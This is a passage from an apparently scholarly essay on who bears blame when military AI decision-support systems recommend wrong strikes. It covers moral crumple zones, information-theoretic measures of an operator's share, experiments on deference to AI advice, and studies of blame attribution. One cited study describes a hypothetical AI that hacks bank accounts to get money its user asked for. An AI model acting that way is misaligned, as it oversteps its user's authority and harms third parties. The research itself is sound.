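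Simpson concludes that a commander who follows the official guidance on using the system is not to blame if its plan fails. If anyone is to blame, it is the people or institution that authorised the system and regulates its use. He also applies this to unsurprising advice, since the authorisation covers every recommendation the system makes. The same reasoning applies to praise, because a general who wins by following the software has done what she was supposed to do. Simpson predicts a "post-heroic era of warfare" in which commanders above the lowest levels no longer become famous for their judgement.

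He accepts that sometimes nobody deserves blame. An institution can be responsible for fielding a system that kills a civilian by mistake and still be blameless, if the expected harm was proportionate and the system met the limits on risk to non-combatants that he and Vincent Müller proposed in earlier work.

### Warning signs and rejected advice

AlphaGo is weaker support for the first premise than it appears. Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and the winner is known within hours. A later version of the program learned by playing itself 4.9 million times, which no military can do with a real enemy. AlphaGo also made some odd-looking moves in the one game it lost, and those were mistakes, so the fact that a move looks wrong to experts is not much evidence that it is brilliant.

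Simpson accepts some of this. He notes that exercises never include the actual enemy, and that even after a battle nobody can know whether the rejected plan would have worked better. But these admissions make the second premise harder to defend. If nobody can tell how the alternatives would have turned out, it is hard to see how anyone could establish the general reliability that the commander is supposed to rely on.

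General reliability is also an average, and it may be a poor guide to surprising recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations in exercises. Of the 900 ordinary ones, 97 percent are good, and of the 100 surprising ones, 60 percent are good. The overall figure is 93 percent. A commander who accepts a surprising plan because the system is "93 percent reliable" badly overestimates the chance that the plan is good. The testers could have told her this if they had kept separate records for the two kinds of recommendation.

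For individual targets, the second premise is mostly false. The colonel can check whether ambulances park outside a warehouse without understanding why the software flagged it. It is much harder to check a plan for a whole battle without following the reasoning behind it.

This affects how far the argument excuses a commander who ignores warning signs. Simpson's argument excuses a commander only if she follows the guidance and confirms that the system suits her circumstances. If the guidance tells users to check the age of a database entry and she doesn't, the argument doesn't excuse her. A warning sign that the guidance never mentions is a harder case. Suppose that three strikes in one week hit buildings whose use had changed, and the manual doesn't mention old data. Read literally, Simpson's rule would still excuse her for a fourth strike of the same kind.

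Simpson's own reasoning suggests that the commander's excuse cannot be permanent. She is excused because the people who certified the system know more about its reliability than she does, and that may no longer be true once she has seen it fail three times. Simpson also stresses that enemies adapt quickly, so a system that passed its tests in spring could be unreliable by autumn, and commanders in the field will usually notice before the testers do. The excuse should end once she learns that the system is unreliable. This would bring Simpson's position close to the legal rule that a commander is answerable for what a reasonable check would have revealed.

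Simpson says that commanders have a duty to follow the system's recommendation insofar as their military knows that doing so will achieve the objective better, with less risk to their own personnel and civilians. A commander could therefore be blamed for losing after overriding such a system, but not for losing after following it. An officer worried about her career would be safest approving everything, and the human check would then stop very few bad strikes, even among those a careful person could have caught. A military that wants the check to work would have to protect reasonable rejections as firmly as Simpson wants to protect reasonable acceptances. A duty to follow advice also could not override the legal duty to verify a target.

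### Moral crumple zones and "cooked apples"

Simpson describes where blame ought to go, but other writers think that in practice it will stop at the nearest person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, quotes her explanation that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. The column's examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

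Law can produce this result, as it has in aviation. According to Slate (2016), US regulations make pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even when an autopilot and a flight management system control nearly everything it does, and courts have consistently upheld the rule.

Devitt (2022) applies the idea to military targeting. People often attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples" (soldiers who kill on purpose) or "mad apples" (soldiers who can no longer make sound decisions). Devitt adds "cooked apples", who are good soldiers in an impossible position. Software has nudged or forced them into agreeing with its assessment, and after a disaster society punishes them because it wants to hold someone accountable. The people who created, fielded and maintained the system may face few consequences.

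Devitt judges whether blame is fair by asking whether the operator understood the situation, could intervene and was free to decide. A misinformed person is not to blame unless she caused her own ignorance. By this standard, an analyst who sees a yellow box with no date has a good excuse, unless she switched off the panel that would have shown the date.

Devitt's main civilian example is the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software kept reclassifying her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had earlier made the safety settings less sensitive because they were distracting test drivers, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The remaining operator was on her phone, and she, not the company, was held criminally liable. Devitt concedes that the operator could have prevented the death by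 watching the road, but objects that Uber had given her a task people are known to do badly. Since the Second World War, when British radar operators missed more signals as their watches went on, researchers have studied how attention drifts during long periods of monitoring.

The case supports sharing the blame better than it supports excusing the operator. A driver with limited control still has some, and she uses it badly if she looks at her phone. Uber's decision to remove the second crew member made that failure more likely, which is a reason to blame Uber too. Similarly, an analyst who has three minutes and spends them checking the target is in a different moral position from one who spends them on something else.

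Devitt's military example is the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz. The US punishments included reprimands, removal from command and retraining, and Médecins Sans Frontières never got an answer when it asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. But the blame for Kunduz reached a general, and nobody was blamed for the Kabul drone strike. These cases make it hard to predict that operators will generally be scapegoats, because an institution sometimes protects its operators along with everyone else. Devitt allows for both the danger that an organisation is too complex for anyone to assign responsibility and the danger that its leaders blame someone convenient to limit the political damage.

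Simpson would agree with much of her complaint. He imagines a future ship defence system that has to hit 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to give approval. This would give the navy someone to hold liable, but he calls it exploitative because the operator could not make an informed decision. Devitt also worries about operators who blame themselves. Some will feel little responsibility for what they approve, while others will feel much more than their part justifies and suffer lasting psychological harm.

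She proposes asking operators, before a system is fielded, when during a decision they felt free, capable and responsible. The answers could reveal a bad design early, for example if most analysts say they stopped feeling free to object once the score appeared. But the answers would not show who was actually responsible, since an analyst can feel in control of a process whose outcome is already settled.

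### Moving the blame upwards

Several writers have tried to answer Sparrow by finding other people to hold responsible. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already offers a way to divide responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, even if that agreement is the person's only connection to the harm.

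If a defence minister agreed in advance to take the blame for any failure of a system, victims' families would be sure to have someone to question, and she might think harder before approving it. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If the minister did everything properly, her resignation after a bad strike would satisfy a demand for accountability without identifying a fault. It could even protect a careless official lower down, because investigators would already have someone to blame.

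Schulzke's approach fits decision-support systems better, because a hierarchy contains people with definite duties, such as maintaining the database or choosing the cut-off score. But it works only if somebody neglected one of those duties. In *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, Holland Michel (2024) points out that some machine errors are practically impossible for a user to detect, and that holding the user responsible for them would be unreasonable. He adds that it is "not entirely fair" to blame the people who built and tested the system either, if they acted in good faith and nobody knew about the problem.

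That is a difficulty for Simpson as well. Moving blame from the commander to the people who authorised the system achieves little if they can also say that they could not have known. Their excuse is weaker than the commander's in one respect, though, because they had months to look for faults. If they ran too few tests to find an error, not knowing about it is no defence. They also choose how much risk to accept. An official who fields a system after tests show that 5 percent of its recommendations are wrong knows that it will misjudge some buildings, even if she doesn't know which ones.

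Holland Michel wants to ask whether a new tool makes it more or less likely that anyone will be held accountable for harm, rather than whether a human is in the loop. He calls the extent of that accountability a military's "accountability surface". Better accuracy does not ensure accountability, because a system that rarely kills civilians can still leave nobody answerable when it does. He also thinks that adding people to a decision can make it harder to work out who was responsible. In the case of the warehouse that became a clinic, a third approver would give the others one more person to blame, unless that approver had a separate duty, such as confirming the building's current use.

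### Measuring the operator's share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University, Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, have tried to put a number on how much an operator contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual influence on what happens. They distinguish it from role responsibility, meaning the duties that her job gives her. They define the operator's share as

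Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Here Z is the action someone finally carries out, Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements the automated part of the system takes, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selects. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. The denominator is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows nothing about the case. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows everything the machine measured and concluded. That remaining uncertainty must come from the person, so the fraction is her unique share.

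If the machine gives one of two answers and the person always has the final word, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X), where Y is the machine's answer and X is the person's choice. Suppose that the software examines 1,000 buildings and recommends a strike on 500 of them and no strike on the other 500. One operator always follows it. A second departs from it 10 percent of the time in each direction, so she strikes 450 of the buildings it recommends and 50 of those it does not. A third ignores it and tosses a coin. All three strike about 500 buildings, so H(X) is 1 bit in each case. For the second operator, the remaining uncertainty is

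−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

| Operator | Uncertainty left once the machine's answer is known | Total uncertainty | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Departs 10% of the time | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

Douer and Meyer then calculated the share for a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has her own, independent evidence. Their example is a weapon that detects and classifies targets but needs a person to approve each engagement, so it closely resembles a decision-support system. Her share falls below 20 percent if the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is three times as good. When the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60 percent if both are accurate and 60 to 80 percent if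 both are poor, because poor advice gives her little reason to change her mind.

Her share also depends on her values. An analyst who dreads killing civilians much more than the designers did will override the machine more often, even if it is better than she is at recognising targets. In one calculation, a large difference in these values raised the operator's share from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

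Douer and Meyer conclude that policies requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, since the person may contribute almost nothing. This is a convincing warning to policymakers, but their measure of the person's contribution leaves out much that matters when assigning blame.

Most importantly, the score leaves out effort. An analyst who carefully checks every target and finds nothing to correct gets a 0, and so does one who clicks "approve" without looking. The score also doesn't measure whether the operator's changes were improvements. If the machine is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 buildings, half of them in each direction, an operator who reverses those 100 answers gets the same score, 0.47, as one who reverses 100 correct answers, even though the first gets every building right and the second gets 200 wrong.

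The formula measures what the operator adds beyond the machine's answer, which is different from how much she relied on it. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores 0, because anyone who knows the machine's answer can predict hers. One who never looks at the machine can also score well below 1 if she is accurate. If she and the machine are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82 percent of buildings because both are usually right, and her score will be 0.68.

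The score also depends on which cases the investigator counts. Suppose the software screens 1,000 buildings, silently discards 900 and sends 100 to an analyst, who approves 99. Over all 1,000 buildings, her share is about 0.02, which could make her look like a rubber stamp. But if the investigator has records only for the 100 buildings sent to her, the software's answer is the same in every case and can't explain any variation in her choices. Her share is then 1, which could suggest that only her judgment mattered, although she did the same work.

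### Judging a single decision

Even a well-calculated share of responsibility is an average over many decisions, and an inquiry usually concerns one. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli dairy, where a sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. The alert is right 99.975 percent of the time. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels on average, and checking the tank first costs 750 in lost production. Even an operator who suspects a false alert saves money on average by obeying it, so the best policy is always to obey, and the operator's share is zero. Several colleagues nevertheless considered the operator fully responsible for ruining a tank of milk.

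The colleagues had a point, at least about what the operator could have done. In the scenario they were judging, the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour before, and a full tank normally lasts about four hours. Anyone who knew this would have had excellent reason to doubt the alert. The supervisor was out of the room, and the operator did not ask him. A figure of zero, based on the operator's usual rough memory of which tanks are full, cannot show whether the operator should have asked that morning.

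Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, recognise that the average cannot be used to judge a single event, and propose two measures for that purpose. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other how reasonable her choice was, given what she knew at the time.

Douer and Meyer illustrate both with an operator who rejects a correct warning. One object in five is a real target. The software flags 69 percent of real targets and 7 percent of everything else, so a flag on its own means a 72 percent chance that the object is a target. The operator is generally less accurate than the software, but in this case her own evidence alone would put the chance at 1 percent. Combining the two gives 8 percent. Douer and Meyer assign 10 points to a correct decision, minus 10 to a mistaken acceptance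 and minus 20 to a mistaken rejection. Accepting the warning is then worth −8.4 points on average, and rejecting it is worth 7.6. She therefore rejects it, but the object turns out to be a target.

By their measures, 79 percent of the information came from her, and her choice was entirely reasonable despite the result. This is a problem for Simpson's duty to comply. The software was better than the operator overall, but following it in this case would have been a mistake given what she knew. An operator has only the software's general reliability to go on when she has no evidence of her own about the case. She may have none when the software proposes a baffling battle plan, but an analyst with a drone overhead usually has some.

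Douer and Meyer's reasonableness measure has a technical weakness, because its scores depend on the units used to value outcomes. They calculate it as e raised to the power of the difference in expected points between the chosen option and the best one, so the best option always scores 100 percent. In one of their examples, the weaker option is about 0.24 points behind and scores 78 percent. If the same values were written in units a tenth of the size, the difference would be 2.4 points and the score would drop to 9 percent for the same decision. It is safer to use the expected values to judge which choice was better and by how much, and to treat the percentage with suspicion.

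Someone also has to decide how much each kind of error counts. Treating a missed target as twice as bad as a mistaken strike might suit missile defence, but it would be hard to justify for bombing a town. An investigator would also need to know how strong the operator's own evidence was, and her memory of her doubts may change once she learns what the building was. A note written before the strike, recording what she saw and how sure she was, would be much more reliable than her memory.

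## Experiments and surveys on following advice and being blamed

Douer and Meyer's model concerns a rational operator who knows how good the software is. Real operators may trust it too much or too little. To measure this, some researchers give people a simulated military task, have an adviser disagree with them, and count how often they change their minds. Others describe a harmful decision and ask people who deserves the blame. The two are connected because an operator who expects more blame for rejecting a recommendation than for accepting it has a reason to accept it, whatever she thinks of the target.

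### How often people follow wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a first experiment in which 135 people from a university played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded all participants that mistakes could kill children.

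The robot's opinion was random, but the participants did not know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed their answer 67.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than chance. A plain machine that displayed its answer as text changed people's minds nearly as often as a talking humanoid did.

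Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so it made sense to defer to the robot if it seemed more capable. In the second experiment, people rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to believe the robot was more capable without evidence, even though it had introduced itself as fallible. An analyst in a targeting cell usually hears how good the system is from its developer or her superiors. If they exaggerate, she may defer just as readily, and they will bear much of the fault.

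Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real target identification. It was a memory test, so participants had nothing to check the robot's answer against. The results are most relevant to an operator with no independent evidence, and less relevant to one who can replay the drone video. Participants also showed some caution, since they were less willing to change a judgement from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians.

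Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran an earlier and much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which people could judge the evidence for themselves. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. An adviser then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when they thought the adviser had been tested.

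Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on people's prior knowledge of AI. In their statistical model, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to recognise its limits. However, they counted every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake, so the curve measures reliance on advice more than automation bias. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 when practising, little better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

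### Soldiers compared with the public

Soldiers might do better, since they have training and expect to use such systems in real operations. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. After adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the young civilians 18.2 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been tested as when it was still in training, while this made little difference to the civilians.

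These rates cover all the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong, including those in which the participant had already made the same mistake and so had no right answer to give up. During the practice session, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If those scores are a rough guide to their first answers in the test, cadets gave up a right answer after wrong advice about 11 percent of the time and the public about 35 percent. Both figures are well below the reversal rates in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that participants in the aircraft test had a guide to the wing and tail shapes and could use it to check the advice.

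Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Only 45 percent of the invited cadets took part, in return for very little course credit. The civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this. Most importantly, cadets identifying aircraft in a 12-minute survey have no superior officer waiting for the answer and no lives at stake.

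How often cadets overrule a correct AI system is still unclear. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make mistaken rejection far more common than mistaken acceptance. But the comparison seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the cadet and the AI disagreed. It contains 516 rounds, and about 524 would be expected from 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in about four rounds out of nine. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as having rejected its advice.

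Improving the software may make the human check worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong about 5 buildings in 100 and its operators catch half the errors, so 2.5 remain. A better version is wrong about only 2, but its operators have come to trust it and catch one error in ten, so 1.8 remain. The better version still leads to fewer bad strikes, but its operators prevent only 0.2 per 100 buildings, down from 2.5.

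### Advice from a machine and advice from a person

People also follow bad advice from other people, so a high rate of deference to software does not by itself show that people defer more to machines. Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison. Kahn and colleagues compared an AI with a human analyst and found no significant difference in how often cadets changed their answers.

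Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, made the same comparison after participants had spent much longer with their assistant. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The assistant helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The cadets then used a five-point scale to choose between soldiers' lives and civilians' lives in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would lead to 6 million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would lead to 4 million.

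The assistant first recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 49 percent of the cadets advised by a robot changed their choice, as did 48 percent of those advised by a person. The assistant then recommended protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. Sixteen of them returned to their original choice.

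The dilemma has no correct answer, so these changes cannot be counted as mistaken acceptances. All the cadets received advice, in the same order, so some might have changed their minds simply because Tossell and colleagues asked them again. But the similarity between the two groups suggests that much of the problem lies in how people take advice from any source they regard as competent. Software can still mislead more people than a human analyst can, because a faulty program can give the same wrong advice to every headquarters that uses it.

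In all these experiments, participants gave their own answer before they received any advice, a safeguard that real procedures often lack. Holbrook and colleagues recommend a similar step, a period of deliberation before the AI's recommendation appears, and cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in software for planning healthy meals. In targeting, the software usually flags the building before the analyst looks at it. Analysts who have not formed their own opinion may defer more than the experimental participants did.

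### Time pressure and feeling responsible

Sense of agency is a person's feeling that she controls her actions and their effects. Psychologists can ask about it directly or measure it indirectly by having people estimate the time between an action and its result. People who feel less in control tend to give longer estimates. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020) used the indirect method to compare junior cadets with civilians. The civilians' sense of agency dropped when someone ordered them to act, while the cadets' sense of agency was about equally low whether they were following orders or choosing freely. Soldiers may therefore feel less in control than civilians even when no software is involved.

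Researchers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels have since added AI advice. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers played drone pilots who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In the easy cases, participants attacked 96 percent of the time when an attack was clearly justified and 2 percent of the time when it was not. In the hard cases, where attacking could kill civilians but holding fire could endanger allied troops, they attacked 60 percent of the time. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. After each decision, they saw the result and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

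Participants rated their own responsibility at 75.2 on average without AI and 69.1 with it. The drop is statistically clear but small, about six points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible for what they did. The average rating was also slightly lower with 4 seconds to decide (70.8) than with 15 (73.3). Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and to change their decisions, but they report no effect of either the AI or the time limit on how often participants attacked. With only 36 participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

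The same group found that an AI with a consistent leaning influenced decisions in morally difficult cases. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, cadets did a similar task with no AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. They said they felt less responsible with either AI, but on the indirect measure their sense of agency rose in the difficult cases. How responsible people say they feel may therefore differ from how much control they feel.

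This complicates Devitt's proposal to ask operators, before a military fields a system, when they feel free and responsible. Their ratings would probably fall a little with any software on the screen, so a small drop would not prove that the design was bad. Comparing two designs would be more useful than a single score.

The evidence that haste weakens checking is stronger outside these moral dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft in which people who assigned unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. They also describe a luggage-screening experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which cutting the time from 9 seconds to 4.5 affected performance both with and without a decision aid. Some of the mistakes people make in a hurry would therefore happen without any software,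 so a fair test must give analysts the same time limit whether or not they use the system.

### Whom people blame

How much observers blame an AI system or its user depends heavily on who seems to have made the decision. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked online participants in Britain and the United States about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to steal, participants rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100 and the user's at 50. When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

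Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. This version is closest to a decision-support system, and participants consistently saw the person as the greater cause of the harm. When another version added the developer to the story, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one than before, while the AI's share stayed the same. People's judgement of an operator may therefore depend on whether an inquiry mentions the company that built the software.

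The comparison with targeting is loose, however. Someone who hacks a bank on an AI's instructions knows that he is stealing, while the colonel who bombs a clinic on the software's recommendation thinks it is a weapons store. That false belief is her main excuse. The hacker in Carro and Lagnado's story has no such excuse, so people would probably judge the colonel less harshly than responses to the story suggest.

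Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied an honest mistake instead. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had processed loans badly, for example by discriminating against some applicants. One member was an employee and the other was either a second employee or an AI. Nothing in the story indicated which of them had caused the error. Participants then rated how responsible the first employee was on a 100-point scale. In some versions, they had to imagine being that employee.

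| Study and participants | Person rated | Working with a human colleague | Working with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302) | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 (602), serious harm | Someone else | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 2 (602), minor harm | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3 (296) | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 (601) | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| 4 (601) | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |

People held the human more responsible when the human's partner was an AI, even if that meant taking more responsibility themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to participants seeing the AI as bound by its instructions and so assuming that the person must have been free to act differently.

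The Belgian cadets felt less responsible with an AI than they did alone, whereas the bank study compared working with an AI to working with a colleague. These seemingly contradictory results could both be true if people feel most responsible alone, somewhat less with an AI, and least with another person. If a headquarters that used to have two analysts check every target replaced one of them with a program, the remaining analyst would probably be blamed more for a bad strike than either of the original two was, although she may have no more control over the outcome. This would be a version of Elish's moral crumple zone, and the bank study provides some of the few figures relevant to how large the effect might be. However, those figures come from imaginary loans, and no participant's career was at stake.

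Explanations from the software may do less to redirect blame than their supporters hope. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people. Giving a simple explanation for an AI's decision did not affect how much people blamed the AI, its developers or its users. An openly discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developers and users, but not for the AI. How much participants blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine.

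The wording of a report can matter too. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, describe an experiment by Petersen and Almor in which some participants read that "Dr. AI advised" a course of action, while others read that someone had used the AI system to advise it. The wording changed how participants assigned responsibility, especially those with little experience of such systems. Readers of an inquiry report may therefore assign responsibility differently if it says "Lavender identified the man as a militant" than if it says "officers used Lavender to identify the man as a militant", although the facts are the same.

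### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

None of these blame experiments compares an operator who accepted a wrong recommendation with one who rejected a right one. Kahn and colleagues cite older studies that consistently found that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. When the software recommends a strike, accepting is the action and rejecting is the inaction, so these findings suggest that people would blame a commander who bombs a clinic more than one who spares a rocket store.

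People seem to judge machines by a different standard. Tossell and colleagues summarise research in which people blamed humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction, although the difference shrank when the robot looked more human. Carro and Lagnado describe an early example, a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to make the choice with the best overall result. But in such dilemmas the human or the robot decides alone, and no operator has to explain why she overruled an adviser.

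In a 2021 mock-jury experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they showed no similar preference for a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care. A doctor worried about a lawsuit would therefore be safest following the AI whenever it recommends standard care.

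Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a patient suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them the AI's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist. This makes sense, because a radiologist has a much better excuse for ignoring a system that often raises false alarms than one that rarely does. Military investigators who know only that an operator overruled a correct warning, and not how many false warnings she had seen that week, are likely to judge her too harshly.

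The medical experiments are an imperfect guide to blame in war. In the medical cases, a harmed patient brings the complaint whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and jurors know the outcome. In targeting, the victims of wrongly accepted advice are usually foreigners with little access to the attacker's courts, and a mistaken rejection may never come to light. Officers would also judge a colleague by military customs that online participants don't know. The experiments are better evidence of how the public would react to a well-publicised failure than of what an operator's own superiors would do.

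### What people say they think of AI

Surveys give a rough idea of the attitudes behind these judgements. Across the nine countries Horowitz and Kahn studied, about 46 percent of respondents agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while 43 percent thought it dangerous. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets were both more enthusiastic about AI's possible benefits and more worried about its dangers than the young civilians were. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points. More of the young civilians agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that military respondents trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how armed forces should use and oversee it.

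General trust in AI is a poor measure of the error rate people would tolerate. Horowitz and Kahn infer that the public has different thresholds of error for people and machines, because participants were more willing to follow an undertested AI than an undertrained analyst, but more willing to follow a tested analyst than a tested AI. However, participants were choosing whose opinion to take about a picture of an aircraft. A person could follow an AI on that and still refuse to accept one mistaken strike in twenty. A survey of what the public would tolerate has to give respondents numbers, including how many mistakes people make without the system and how many strikes it would add.

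### How expected blame could push operators towards acceptance

An operator who wants above all to avoid trouble will compare the blame she expects from each choice. Let p be the chance, in her opinion, that a recommendation to strike is wrong. If she accepts, she expects p × a × A, where a is the chance that a mistaken strike comes to light and A is the blame for it. If she rejects, she expects (1 − p) × r × R, where r is the chance that a missed target comes to light and R is the blame for that, plus any penalty c that her superiors attach to every rejection. She accepts when

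p × a × A < (1 − p) × r × R + c.

Suppose she would be blamed equally for either mistake, so that A and R are both 1. Suppose also that four out of five mistaken strikes come to light, but only one in twenty missed targets. If her superiors don't mind rejections, she accepts only when the chance of a mistake is below 6 percent. She would then be very cautious because mistaken rejections rarely come to light, which is in line with the research on action and inaction.

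The result changes if her superiors judge her by how many targets she approves, as one of +972 Magazine's sources described. In the second row below, the penalty for each rejection is a fifth of the penalty for being caught in a mistaken strike. In the third, she also expects only half the usual blame for a mistaken strike because she followed an authorised system. The last row describes air defence, where nobody penalises rejections themselves, but 95 percent of missed targets are discovered, often because the missile hits something.

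| Situation | Highest chance of error at which she still accepts |
|---|---|
| Targeting, with no penalty for rejections | 6% |
| Targeting, with a penalty for every rejection | 29% |
| The same, with half the blame for following the system | 56% |
| Air defence, with no penalty for rejections | 54% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how an operator with no automation bias could approve targets that she thinks are more likely wrong than right. She would be responding sensibly to her incentives. Training her to question the software would achieve little, because she already questions it.

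The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. The medical experiments suggest that following a system's advice can protect a person from blame, at least when the advice is conventional. But Nyilasy and colleagues found that people working with an AI took on more responsibility than people working with a colleague. An operator who expects this may think the software offers little protection.

There is some direct evidence that people use AI to reduce their own responsibility. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less, and those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. The second finding is only a correlation, and some people may have assigned responsibility to the AI afterwards to justify using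 it. Handing over a decision also differs from receiving a recommendation and having to approve it.

Self-blame could have a similar effect. Horowitz and Kahn cite work by Leah Chong and colleagues, who found that people often blamed themselves for errors and kept relying on an AI that performed badly. An analyst who accepts a wrong recommendation might lose confidence in her own judgement and accept more of the system's recommendations as a result.

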